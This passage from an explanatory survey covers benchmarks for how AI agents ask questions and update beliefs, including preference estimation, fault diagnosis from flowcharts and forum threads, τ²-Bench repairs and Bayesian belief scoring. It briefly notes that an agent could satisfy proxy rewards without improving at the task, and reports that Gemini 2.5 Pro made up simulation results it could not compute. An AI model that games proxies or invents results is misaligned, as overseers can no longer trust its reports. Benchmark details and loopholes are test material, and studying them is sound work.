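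PE-G probably has eight attributes in total. The larger of PE-F's two sizes is eight, and so is the number of attributes in the default data file in the code that Zou and colleagues published with the earlier paper. That file also has ten films to ask about and ten unseen ones. The number of comparisons the agent can make in the ten turns is less certain. The formal description defines a turn as a question, a reply and an update, which would allow ten comparisons. However, the prompt numbers action and update rounds separately, and if the limit counts those rounds, the agent gets only five.

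The difference between five and ten questions matters most when each question compares two attributes. The agent then needs at least seven questions to link all eight attributes and get some evidence about how each weight compares with the rest. Five questions are too few for this, while ten leave three spare. When each question compares three attributes, four questions are enough.

### How much does a score mean?

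Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction down to 0 for vectors at right angles. It ignores length, which suits a test in which the replies reveal nothing about length. The similarity between a guess g and the true weights w is

cos(g, w) = Σ gᵢwᵢ / (√Σgᵢ² · √Σwᵢ²)

The agent's starting guess sets all D weights to 0.5. The 0.5 cancels out, leaving Σwᵢ / (√D · √Σwᵢ²). If each true weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its average is 1/2 and the average of its square is 1/3. The sums are then about D/2 and D/3, and the similarity is

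(D/2) / (√D · √(D/3)) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87

An agent that has asked nothing already scores about 0.87 out of 1, so it can gain at most about 0.13. The PE-G threshold of 0.03 is a little under a quarter of that. The starting guess is off by an angle of about 30 degrees, and the agent has to reduce this to about 26 degrees to reach the threshold.

The room for improvement also varies between users. With only two attributes, the user with weights of 0.9 and 0.5 would start at 0.96. A user who cares almost equally about everything starts so close to 1 that no agent could gain 0.03. Such users are rare with eight attributes, but a typical user may still start about 0.05 above or below the average.

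The same approximation shows what different states of knowledge are worth when there are eight attributes.

| What the agent knows | Weights it writes | Cosine similarity, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 for all | 0.87 |
| Nothing, but it picks four attributes at random | 1 for those, 0 for the rest | 0.61 |
| The more important attribute in each of three separate pairs | 0.67 and 0.33 in each pair, 0.5 for the other two | 0.90 |
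| Which four attributes matter most | 1 for those, 0 for the rest | 0.88 |
| Which four attributes matter most | 0.72 for those, 0.28 for the rest | 0.95 |
| The full ranking | evenly spaced from 0.89 down to 0.11 | 0.97 |

Three clean comparisons are therefore enough, on average, to pass the PE-G threshold, provided the agent turns the replies into sensible numbers. The two rows about the four most important attributes show how much those numbers affect the score. Both agents know the same things, but the one that writes 1 and 0 gains about 0.02 and fails, while the one that writes 0.72 and 0.28 gains about 0.08 and passes easily. A low score can therefore mean that an agent learned little, or that it learned a good deal but gave estimates that were too extreme.

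This casts doubt on the earlier version's threshold, which required a similarity of 0.88 regardless of the starting guess. With eight uniformly distributed weights, a rough calculation suggests that an agent that wrote 0.5 for every weight and ignored every reply would pass for 40% to 50% of users. None of the three untrained models did clearly better than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.7%, did far worse. It must often have moved its guess away from the truth, perhaps by writing weights that were too extreme. Zou and colleagues note that agents would almost always earn the reward if the threshold were below 0.80, as expected if they start at about 0.87.

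PE-F and PE-G fix this problem by measuring improvement over the starting guess, so an agent that never updates scores 0. An agent can still score above 0 on PE-G by luck. Suppose it ignores the replies and shifts its guess in a random direction, changing each weight by about 0.13. With eight attributes and a typical user, it would gain more than 0.03 about one time in eight.

| Untrained model | PE-G, 2 attributes | PE-G, 3 attributes | PE-F, 8 attributes | PE-F, 6 attributes |
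|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17.1 | 21.2 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 | 12.3 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The PE-G columns give the percentage of conversations that passed the threshold. Most of these percentages are not far above the 12% or 13% that luck could produce. The earlier version had 300 test cases. If PE-G has the same number, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so the small differences between models on two attributes mean very little. o4-mini's 21.2% on three attributes is the clearest sign that an untrained model used the replies.

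The PE-F columns give the average size of the improvement, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The other columns use a different scale, so the lower PE-F scores do not show that PE-F is harder. All three models did better with six attributes than with eight, as the result Yao and colleagues cite would predict. Training raises several scores in this table considerably, but a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model asked better questions.

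Neither version requires the agent to report how sure it is. In the POMDP, a belief would be a probability distribution over all possible weight vectors, but the agent reports only a single vector. A weight of 0.5 can mean either that the agent has found the attribute's weight to be middling or that it has never asked about that attribute.

### What exact answers buy and what they cost

In all these versions, a few lines of arithmetic simulate the user. This simulated user takes very little compute, gives every model the same replies, and can't invent facts, as the simulated patients in MediQ sometimes did. Scoring doesn't need a human judge or a second language model. Badola and colleagues chose fixed rules for this reason, and Zou and colleagues could generate as many training conversations as they needed. Because the true weights are known, a tester can also compute which weights are still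 possible after every reply and compare the agent's guess with them.

A drawback of PE-G is that the agent never has to doubt a reply. It can permanently rule out any preferences that contradict one, which would be an overreaction with real people. Someone who finds two films about equally appealing may choose either one, and may choose differently the next day. In the usual statistical models of choice, such as the Bradley–Terry model, a person is more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it, but never certain to. With such a user, an agent has to weigh replies against each other and sometimes repeat a question, which is never useful in PE-G.

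A noisy user's answers would give some information about the length of the weight vector, which an exact user's answers cannot. If people waver more when the difference is small, an agent can estimate the size of the difference from how often they waver. An agent that does well on PE-G has had no practice at using this kind of evidence.

The exact user also removes language from the task. The agent receives a table of every attribute relevant to the user's taste and writes its PE-G questions as numbers. It never has to find out that a viewer avoids films with dogs in danger, or work out what "a bit slow, but in a good way" implies about pace. Gated comparisons are even less realistic, since few people could say which of two films they would prefer if only the soundtrack and the pace counted. The weights also stay the same throughout the questioning, though real preferences can change.

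## How do the fault-diagnosis tests work?

Fault-diagnosis tests use ordinary language, unlike preference-estimation tests. A customer describes a problem with a car, laptop or phone, and the agent has to find the cause. The tests differ in how much help they give the agent. The oldest provides a flowchart with every question to ask. Later tests provide only a list of possible faults, or no list, and one set of telecom tasks also requires the agent to get the fault repaired.

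### Following a flowchart

Raghu and colleagues based FloDial on 12 flowcharts for problems such as an overheating laptop or a car that won't start. Each node is a question, each branch is a possible answer, and each path ends in a solution. The researchers turned the paths into outlines of conversations, paid crowd workers to rephrase the lines, and combined the results into 1,369 dialogues. They then doubled the total to 2,738 by swapping equivalent phrasings between dialogues.

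The dialogues require the agent to do more than read the chart's questions in order. The customer's first message gives the main complaint and often answers a question further along the path, so the agent may have to skip questions. Customers also interrupt with questions of their own. For example, a customer who is asked whether the battery reads over 12 volts may ask how to measure that. The agent then has to look up the answer and return to its place in the chart.

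The original task was to write the agent's next line, given the conversation so far, the chart and a set of frequently asked questions. The hard part was understanding each reply well enough to take the right branch. The agent didn't have to choose its own questions or decide when to stop, because the chart already included the questions and the stopping points. It also didn't have to weigh hypotheses, because its position in the chart summed up the answers so far.

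In *FloCA*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zou group that designed PE-G) returned to this task with newer models. In their system, a program holds the chart and lists the branches that leave the current node. The language model picks the branch that fits the customer's reply, and the program moves there, so the model can't jump to an unconnected part of the chart. If no branch fits, the agent stays where it is and asks for clarification. For comparison, the researchers gave models the whole chart as text or as an image. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the customer.

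The table gives the percentage of 484 test conversations that ended at the right node.

| Model | Program holds the chart | Chart as text | Chart as image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.9 | 87.2 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | 78.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.3 | 83.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.9 | 0.2 | not tested |

Llama scored 0.2%, mostly because 86% of its conversations ran out of turns. With the program, it did nearly as well as the much stronger models, so its main difficulty was probably keeping track of where it was in the diagnosis rather than understanding the customer.

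However, the program made GPT-5 worse at choosing where to start in the chart when the customer's first message had already answered some of the early questions. In the 134 conversations where this happened, GPT-5 started at the right node 67.9% of the time when it read the chart as text, but only 24.6% of the time with the program. The FloCA paper explains that its agent is cautious and may start too early in the chart, so it asks for something the customer has already said.

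The agent also can't return to a branch it has ruled out, just as updating by Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. If a customer reports a blown fuse and later finds that the fuse is fine, the agent stays on the wrong branch.

### Guessing among 153 faults

Hu and colleagues removed the flowcharts. They found 153 faults with matching dialogues among the charts' end points, had GPT-4 write a short name for each fault, and picked one dialogue per fault. The agent reads the customer's opening complaint, then has up to 20 turns to ask yes/no questions and name the fault. It sees all 153 names in the closed version and none in the open version.

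The table shows how often directly prompted models found the fault in 2024. All five models are now out of date.

| Model | Success with the list | Success without the list | Average turns in successful calls, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.4% | 31.4% | 16.0 |
| GPT-4 | 43.7% | 38.4% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.1% | 9.2% | 14.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 28.8% | 11.1% | 15.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 14.2% | 11.1% | 16.0 |

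The list helped every model, but by very different amounts. GPT-4 found about eight more of the 153 faults with the list, a difference that could be partly chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro found three times as many faults with the list as without it, so many of its failures in the open version probably happened because it didn't think of the right fault. Even with the list, no model reached 50% when prompted directly, though a planning method from the same paper raised GPT-4 to 67.3%.

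GPT-4 also played the customer, and its prompt named the fault. This is unrealistic, since people who call a support line usually don't know what is wrong. If GPT-4 is told that the brake lines contain air, it can work out how the pedal should feel, whereas a real customer has to press the pedal to find out. People who checked a tenth of the conversations judged 92.9% of the customer's replies to be accurate, so knowing the fault didn't make the replies fully reliable.

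### How many questions should it take?

If all 153 faults are equally likely, the agent starts with log₂ 153 ≈ 7.3 bits of uncertainty. A yes/no reply can remove at most one bit. With the best possible questions, 103 of the faults would take seven questions to single out and the other 50 would take eight. Naming the fault takes one more turn, so an ideal agent would finish in eight or nine. The directly prompted models took 13 to 16 turns even in the calls they got right. (Their averages over all calls were 17 to 19 turns, but a failed call runs to the 20-turn limit, so those figures mostly reflect how often they failed.)

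The prompt explains part of the delay. The instruction to name the fault once the agent had found it did not appear until question 14, so a model that had worked out the fault after eight questions might well have kept asking.

Inaccurate replies also raise the number of questions needed. If the customer gives the wrong answer 7.1% of the time, at random, each reply provides at most about 0.63 bits of information. Reliably identifying one of 153 faults would then take about 11 or 12 questions, only a little fewer than GPT-4 needed in its successful calls.

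But the customer's opening complaint makes some faults more likely than others. In FloDial, the complaint comes from the title of the flowchart, and the 153 faults are spread over 12 charts, or about 13 per chart. An agent that can tell which faults fit the complaint has only about 3.7 bits of information left to find. This takes four good questions if the replies are accurate, or about six at the error rate above, and the models of 2024 were slow by that standard.

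The game also let an agent keep guessing after a wrong answer, so an agent could have skipped the diagnosis and named the 13 or so faults that matched the complaint one after another. With 20 turns, it would usually have reached the right one. Since even the best model failed in more than half of its calls, the models either didn't try this or couldn't tell which faults matched.

### Scores that move by a tenth

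The 2026 version by Zou and colleagues closes this loophole by forbidding the agent to ask whether a particular candidate fault is correct. The agent may ask only yes/no questions. It gets a list of candidate faults and keeps a support score for each, starting at 0.5, as in their version of MediQ. A conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the agent earns a point only if its final diagnosis is correct.

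Qwen2.5-14B simulates the customer. It replies "Yes" or "No" if the question matches a diagnostic item on record for the case, and "Unknown" otherwise. So a sensible question about something not on record wastes a turn, as a question about family history can in MediQ.

The tests have an easy mode and a hard mode, with the same turn limit and scoring. The hard mode probably has a longer list of candidate faults, since the prompt has a blank for their number, though its faults could instead be more alike. Without extra training, o4-mini found the fault in 35.0% of easy cases and 26.3% of hard ones. The figures were 24.3% and 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 24.3% and 17.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

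After a "Yes" or "No", the agent may leave a support score alone or move it up or down by 0.1. After "Unknown", it must leave every score unchanged. Suppose there are five candidate faults, each with a score of 0.5, and only one is consistent with the customer's first reply. Bayes' rule would give that fault a probability of 1, but its score can rise only to 0.6, while the others fall to 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.27 for the right fault and 0.18 for each of the others. Uncertainty, as measured by these rescaled scores, falls by only 0.02 bits, although the reply is enough to remove all 2.32 bits.

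This need not make the diagnosis wrong, since the right fault still has the highest score. The greater danger is that the agent gives a decisive reply no more weight than a faint hint. Suppose a mechanic has just ruled out a brake fluid leak, and the agent only lowers the leak's score from 0.5 to 0.4. If the next two replies seem to fit a leak slightly, the score rises to 0.6, higher than at the start.

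Weak evidence can also add up too fast. If five replies in a row were each 1.5 times as likely under one fault as under any of the other four, Bayes' rule would give that fault a probability of 0.65, but the 0.1 rule allows the agent to raise it to 1 and lower the others to 0. A belief readout from this test is therefore a poor guide to how certain the agent should be, even if the agent follows its instructions perfectly.

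The rule offers some protection against mistakes. If the customer's reply is wrong or the agent misreads it, each score moves by only a tenth, and a later reply can undo the change.

### Faults from real forum threads

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) uses a gentler limit for the same purpose. Its agent keeps a weight for each possible cause and multiplies the weights after each informative answer, much as Bayes' rule does. One answer can at most double one cause's weight relative to another's. The table compares the two limits for five faults that start out equally likely, when every answer points to the same fault as strongly as the rules allow.

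| Replies so far | Support under the 0.1 rule, rescaled | Support under the doubling limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both respond slowly to a decisive answer. But under the doubling limit, a weak hint can change the weights less than a strong one, and no cause's weight drops to zero.

The cases are also closer to real life than FloDial's. Marozzo and Liò collected 303 resolved threads from technical forums, about a third each on electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems, and tested their agent on 100 of them. The possible faults aren't limited to a fixed list. The simulated user knows only what the original poster reported before the solution came up, and says so when it has no information. The reference answer is the solution reported in the thread, which nobody checked independently.

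The agent calls the language model separately for each of three roles. The first interviews the user and proposes a diagnosis. The second keeps the weighted list of causes and can add new ones when an answer supports them. The third looks for an observation that would count against the leading explanation. In the paper's example, a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the two most likely causes are the pressure switch and the motor's starting capacitor. The agent can ask whether the motor hums or stays silent when the pump fails to start. A hum means the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch, but it doesn't prove the capacitor is at fault, since something could be jamming the motor.

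A language model graded each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Naming the right component and the right failure earned 100, and naming only the right broad area earned about 50. The main results below used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent's model.

| Method | Average questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 67.3 |
| Ask up to five questions | 5.0 | 72.3 |
| Reason, then ask as needed | 3.7 | 72.8 |
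| Three-role agent | 5.2 | 79.2 |

The agent could ask up to 20 questions but stopped after about five on average. Most of its score didn't depend on asking, since the same model scored 67.3 from the opening post alone. Ordinary questioning added about five points, and the three roles added six or seven more. The size of the gain from the three roles is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals of the interactive methods overlap. But the three-role agent also scored six to eight points higher than the "reason, then ask" method with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

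Marozzo and Liò also scored the best cause the agent had considered at any point, whether or not it chose that cause. This score was 89.2, ten points above the score for the final answer, so in some cases the agent had considered a better answer than the one it picked. It may have chosen badly, or the user may not have had the fact needed to decide between the causes.

Removing parts of the agent suggests which ones helped. When the agent couldn't add new causes, the score of the best cause it considered fell from 89.2 to 79.3, as expected when the set of possible causes is open. The final score fell to 74.0 without the search for contrary evidence, but only to 78.5 without the weight updates. The agent's numerical belief thus had little effect on its diagnoses, perhaps because it makes the final choice by rereading the conversation rather than by picking the cause with the highest weight.

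A user's wrong guess can mislead the agent. In ten cases, the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess to the user's opening post. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the agent adopted the wrong guess twice, but ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

### Repairing the fault

In all of these tests the fault stays the same while the agent asks about it. In a support call, the agent usually has to fix the fault too, and the customer often has to do part of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a set of telecom tasks in which a customer has no phone service, mobile data or picture messaging. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming. The customer, played by a language model, has a simulated phone and 30 tools for reading or changing its settings. The agent can't control the phone, so it has to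 ask the customer to check the status bar or turn off airplane mode.

These repairs change the hidden state, so the POMDP needs its transition function T again. Barres and colleagues model the call as a decentralised POMDP because both sides act and neither sees everything.

A program creates each task by combining small faults. One function causes a fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. Another lists the steps that repair it, and a third checks whether the service works. The faults come from 15 groups, with at most one from each group in a task. This gives 2,285 combinations, from which the researchers chose 114. Many tasks contain several faults, and the service works only once all of them are fixed.

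The simulated phone also helps keep the customer's replies accurate, since they depend on the phone's actual settings. The customer made errors in 16% of the telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in an older set of retail tasks without such tools.

The score in the telecom tasks depends only on whether the service works at the end, so the agent never has to name the fault or state a belief. The agent also gets a written policy with troubleshooting steps, and it can pass by trying every repair without working out what was wrong. The tasks therefore require less diagnosis than FloDial, though more coordination.

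When the test came out in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without a customer, giving the agent all the tools. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher, so guiding another person accounted for much of the difficulty.

Newer models solve nearly all of these tasks. In spring 2026, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard, which collects scores for 30 models, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Each score means about one failure in 114 tasks, so the test can barely distinguish strong models from one another.

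In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the test, released a successor called *𝜏³-Bench*. It corrects errors in the older tasks, including some in telecom, and adds voice calls and a banking test. In the banking test, the agent has to find the right procedure among 698 internal documents and then carry it out. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when given the exact documents it needed. Even with the right information, the model often failed to act on it correctly.

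## How can good questions be told apart from good belief updates?

It is hard to tell from an agent's final answer which skill it lacks. In the support call from the first section, faults A, B, C and D had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent could ask one question before naming a fault. The table shows how often each of four kinds of agent would name the right fault.

| Question asked | Agent uses the reply | Agent ignores the reply |
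|---|---|---|
| True of A and D (gains 1 bit) | 70% | 40% |
| True of all four faults (gains 0 bits) | 40% | 40% |

Three of the four agents score 40% because each always names A, the most likely fault. One of the three asked an excellent question but didn't use the reply, while another would have used a good reply but never got one. These two need different fixes, and accuracy alone can't tell them apart. A single call can be even more misleading, since a useless question followed by a lucky guess scores higher than a good question followed by a bad update.

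To separate asking good questions from updating beliefs well, researchers have scored every turn, given one model's conversation to another model, and compared the agent's belief with one computed by Bayes' rule.

### Scoring every turn

PE-G, by Zou and colleagues, scores the question and the update separately at each turn. Each score is a proxy, an easily computed quantity that should rise and fall with the skill it stands for.

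| Test | Score for the question | Score for the update |
|---|---|---|
| PE-G | 1 if each film is better on at least one selected attribute, otherwise 0 | cos(wₜ₊₁, w\*) − cos(wₜ, w\*) |
| MediQ | number of facts in the reply that had not come up before | mₜ₊₁ − mₜ |
| FloDial | whether the reply is something other than "Unknown" | whether support for the true fault rises after a "Yes" or "No" |

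In the PE-G row, w\* is the user's true weights and wₜ is the agent's estimate before the update. In the MediQ row, m is the belief margin, which is the support for the correct option minus the support for the strongest wrong one:

m = w(correct) − max w(wrong)

Suppose trazodone is the correct answer in the sleep case, and the agent's scores for diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The agent asks a question, learns one new fact, and changes its scores to 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is now 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the question scores 1 and the update scores 0.3. The lower score for diazepam makes no difference, because diazepam was not the strongest wrong option.

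All three update scores require the true answer, which the tester has on record, because they measure movement towards the truth. But a correct update is one that follows from the evidence. When the evidence is misleading, a correct update can move a belief away from the truth and score badly.

### Correct updates that score badly

Imagine a disease that causes a fever in 70% of patients and a rival disease that causes one in 40%. The agent gives each a probability of 0.5 and asks about fever. The patient has the first disease but happens to be one of the 30% without a fever, and says no. Bayes' rule gives the true disease a new probability of

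0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1/3

The margin falls from 0 to −1/3, so the agent gets a bad score even though it updated its beliefs correctly. An agent that ignored the reply would have scored higher, at 0.

Averaging over many patients helps with this problem. A "yes" raises the probability of the true disease from 0.5 to about 0.64, and because 70% of patients with that disease say yes, the average probability after the question is about 0.55. If the agent updates correctly, no question can lower the average probability of the true disease.

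It can lower the average margin, though. Suppose three diseases remain, each with a probability of 1/3. The true disease causes a rash in half of patients, one rival always causes a rash, and the other never does. Whether or not the patient reports a rash, one rival is ruled out, the other rises to 2/3, and the true disease stays at 1/3. Either reply gives the agent 0.67 bits of information but lowers the margin from 0 to −1/3.

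The margin also rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports two options 60 to 40, an agent that reports 0.6 and 0.4 has an average margin of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. An agent that reports 1 and 0 on the same evidence averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is five times as high, even though it overstates its certainty.

Exact replies remove only some of these difficulties. The theory in Zou and colleagues' paper assumes that each hidden state fixes the reply to each question, so a reply can only rule out wrong candidates, and a correct update can't reduce the probability of the truth. PE-G's simulated user is exact in this way, but the agent there reports a single estimate of the weights, and a good estimate can still move away from the truth. For example, an agent might start from 0.5 and 0.5 when the user's weights are 0.7 for pace and 0.5 for soundtrack. The user's first reply shows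 that pace has more than 4/3 times the weight of soundtrack. Averaging all the weights that remain possible gives a sensible new guess of 0.67 and 0.25, but its cosine similarity to the truth falls from 0.986 to 0.966 because this user's weights are close to the edge of the remaining range.

In FloDial, each possible fault has a separate support score, so a reasonable belief update can count as a failure. If a customer rules out a leak, an agent can reasonably lower the leak's score and leave the others alone. The true fault is now further ahead of the leak, but the update fails because the true fault's own score hasn't risen.

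Zou and colleagues also describe a check for MediQ that avoids some of this. They take the agent's belief before a reply, replace the reply with "Unknown", and let the agent update again. The original update passes if the real reply moved the scores at least as far as "Unknown" did. This can catch an agent that doesn't use the replies, and it doesn't penalize a truthful reply that points away from the correct answer. But it measures only the size of the change, so an agent that raises the wrong option's score after every reply can also pass.

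### Useless questions that score well

Asking about a pair of films that fails PE-G's trade-off indicator never gains information, but asking about a pair that passes can gain very little. Suppose one film is ahead by 9 on pace and behind by 1 on soundtrack. Only a user who gives soundtrack more than nine times the weight of pace would prefer the other film. If all pairs of weights are equally likely, that is one user in 18, and the question gains 0.31 bits. A question about a pair with differences of 4 and −4 gains a full bit at the start, yet both pairs score 1 on the indicator.

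The indicator also doesn't depend on what the agent has already learned. Asking the same question twice would score 1 both times, even though an exact user's second reply adds no information. When Zou and colleagues use the indicator in training, they mark repeated questions as uninformative. This corrects the score for exact repeats, but not for questions whose answers follow from earlier answers.

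Counting new facts in MediQ has a similar weakness. In the sleep case, the question about the woman's bedtime earns a point because her reply contains a new fact, even though that fact doesn't help to choose between two antidepressants. A question earns more points if the reply contains two trivial facts than if it contains only the one fact that determines the answer.

For FloDial, Zou and colleagues wrote a finer version of the question score for training. A question scores +1 if the answer is "Yes", 0 if it is "No" and −1 if it is "Unknown". The score therefore depends on wording. "Does the pedal feel spongy?" and "Does the pedal feel firm?" can split the candidates in the same way, but if the customer's pedal is spongy, the first question scores +1 and the second scores 0.

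The agent also benefits from asking about what it already believes. The table leaves out "Unknown" replies and assumes that each fault determines the answer.

| Chance of "Yes" | Average score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 1 | 0 bits |

The highest-scoring question is one that cannot give the agent any new information, such as asking a customer who has complained about the brakes whether the braking system is the problem.

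### A check with GPT-5

To check whether their conclusions depended on these proxies, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 label questions and updates using a rubric. They compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on the outcome reward alone and one also given feedback on individual turns. Each cell below gives the first version's average, then the second's.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5 labels | Proxy |
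|---|---|---|---|
| PE-G, 3 attributes | Questions | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.05 → 0.83 |
| PE-G, 3 attributes | Updates | 0.24 → 0.46 | −0.01 → 0.01 |
| MediQ | Questions | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.54 |
| MediQ | Updates | 0.36 → 0.67 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
| FloDial, hard | Questions | 0.34 → 0.47 | 0.25 → 0.37 |
| FloDial, hard | Updates | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.13 → 0.79 |

The second version is better in every row, according to both GPT-5's labels and the proxies. This is good evidence that the improvement is real. GPT-5's labels are particularly useful here because the feedback in training came from rules much like the proxies, and an agent could learn to satisfy those rules without getting better at the task. That would distort GPT-5's labels less than the proxies.

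But the check compares averages for two agents. It doesn't show that GPT-5 and a proxy would rate the same turns as good, because a proxy could score many turns wrongly and still rank two very different agents correctly. The MediQ questions give some reason to doubt that the two would agree on individual turns. The number of new facts per question more than doubled, while GPT-5's rating rose by about a fifth. The scales differ, so this is only a hint, but it fits an agent that had learned to collect more facts without choosing them much better.

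### Handing the conversation to another model

A swap experiment does not require scoring individual turns. Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies from an agent's conversations but replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a better updater, either a hand-written rule or a frontier reasoning model. Because the evidence was identical, any difference in the result had to come from the updating.

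When the agent updated its own beliefs, the question score correlated only weakly with the reward, and conversations with better questions received little more reward than the rest. When the stronger model did the updating, the scores for the same questions correlated much more closely with the reward. So the good questions had produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. The stronger model's medical knowledge can't easily explain this, since knowledge that helps regardless of the replies would raise the reward for good and bad questions alike.

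This swap measures how useful a finished transcript is, which is slightly different from how well the agent asks questions. The agent chose its later questions based on its own muddled belief. It might have asked a better second question if it had understood the first reply.

In the film task, Badola and colleagues had one model ask all ten questions and another make the recommendation, then reversed the roles. The scores marked "about" are the estimates given earlier for one model doing both.

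| | Gemini 2.5 Pro recommends | Gemini 2.0 Flash recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro asks | about 84 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash asks | 75.7 | about 67 |

Badola and colleagues rightly conclude that the final step matters a great deal, since a capable model can make up for weak questions by finishing the conversation well. But in this task, the weaker model lost about as much by asking worse questions as by making worse use of the replies. When Pro does both jobs, replacing it with the weaker model as recommender lowers the score to 75.2, and replacing it as questioner lowers the score to 75.7. The half-point difference between these losses is the same whatever Pro's own score was, so it doesn't depend on the estimates.

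The swap doesn't fully separate questioning from belief tracking. Both models wrote down their conclusions as they went, and the model that took over could read them. Flash's questions therefore came with Flash's mistaken inferences, so some of the loss that looks like poor questioning may be poor belief tracking. Passing on only the questions and the user's replies would separate the two better. The recommendation also depends on more than belief tracking, because the model has to work out the value of 40 new films.

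### Comparing the belief with Bayes' rule

Both swaps show only that one model's updates are better than another's. To measure how good an update is in absolute terms, a tester needs a task in which the correct belief can be calculated.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) supplies the evidence itself, so the model asks no questions, and bad ones can't explain its errors. In the simplest of the four tasks, the model sees 100 flips of a biased coin and, after each one, predicts the next. If every bias is equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 0.7 after six heads in eight flips. The researchers read the model's belief from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, and they rotate the letters so that any tendency to pick "A" cancels out.

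The experiment covered seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all old by now, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became nearly certain about a coin that was only moderately biased. An accuracy score would not show this, because a model that gives heads a 95% probability and one that gives it 70% would both guess heads.

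In a second task, the model sees 50 film ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types. It has to infer the type and predict the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measure how far the model's belief is from the correct one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap). The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at inferring the user's type, with a distance of 45 rather than 61, but worse at predicting the rating, with a distance of 53 rather than 28.

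Part of the distance arises because the models were given only each type's average rating for a film, whereas the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. Every model had this handicap, so it doesn't explain why the larger ones were further off. The larger models may have been overconfident in a single rating, as they were with the coin.

The other two tasks have no exact solution. In one of them, which is similar to MediQ, a simulated patient reveals symptoms one message at a time and the model judges how urgent the case is. With simulated patients who described their symptoms accurately, five of the seven models gave less support to the right level of urgency when they replied to the patient as an advisor than when they only read the facts. Taking part in a conversation can evidently make belief tracking harder, even when the model doesn't have to choose the questions.

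Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, let the model choose its own evidence and still separate the two skills. They compare three beliefs:

- the model's own belief, after experiments that the model chose;
- the belief of a passive oracle, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the results of those same experiments;
- the belief of an active oracle, which applies Bayes' rule and also chooses its own experiments.

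The gap between the model and the passive oracle comes from updating alone, while the gap between the model and the active oracle comes from both updating and choosing experiments. Subtracting the first gap from the second would give the part due to the model's choice of experiments, although some of that part would come from choosing on the basis of a wrong belief.

One of their tests, ProteinWorld, asks the model to identify a protein from laboratory measurements. The proteins and experiments are invented, so the model can't answer from memory, and the prompt gives all the probabilities needed for an exact calculation. In one example, the first measurement leaves two realistic candidates, with correct probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. When Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had to reply without reasoning first, it answered 0.643 and 0.357, which favoured the right candidate but with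 far too little confidence. With reasoning switched on, it gave both probabilities exactly.

Filbry and colleagues measure such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) log₂ (p(s) / q(s))

Here p is the oracle's belief and q is the model's. The divergence is 0 when the two match, and about 0.46 bits in the example without reasoning. Unlike the belief margin, it never rewards overconfidence. It becomes very large when the model assigns almost no probability to a candidate that the evidence has not ruled out.

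Reasoning made the same difference across the 40 runs of the simple version of ProteinWorld. Without reasoning, all five models diverged far from the passive oracle, and their final probability for the right protein was over 30 percentage points below the active oracle's. The divergence was close to 0 when the models that could reason did so, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle. A harder version has no exact formula, so the probabilities have to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the results. In one case, it gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Once it could run Python, it wrote a proper simulation and answered 0.266.

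The models in *BayesBench* also had to answer without reasoning, so their errors are probably a poor guide to what a current reasoning model can do with well-specified evidence. The errors are still relevant to an agent that updates its beliefs without stopping to calculate.

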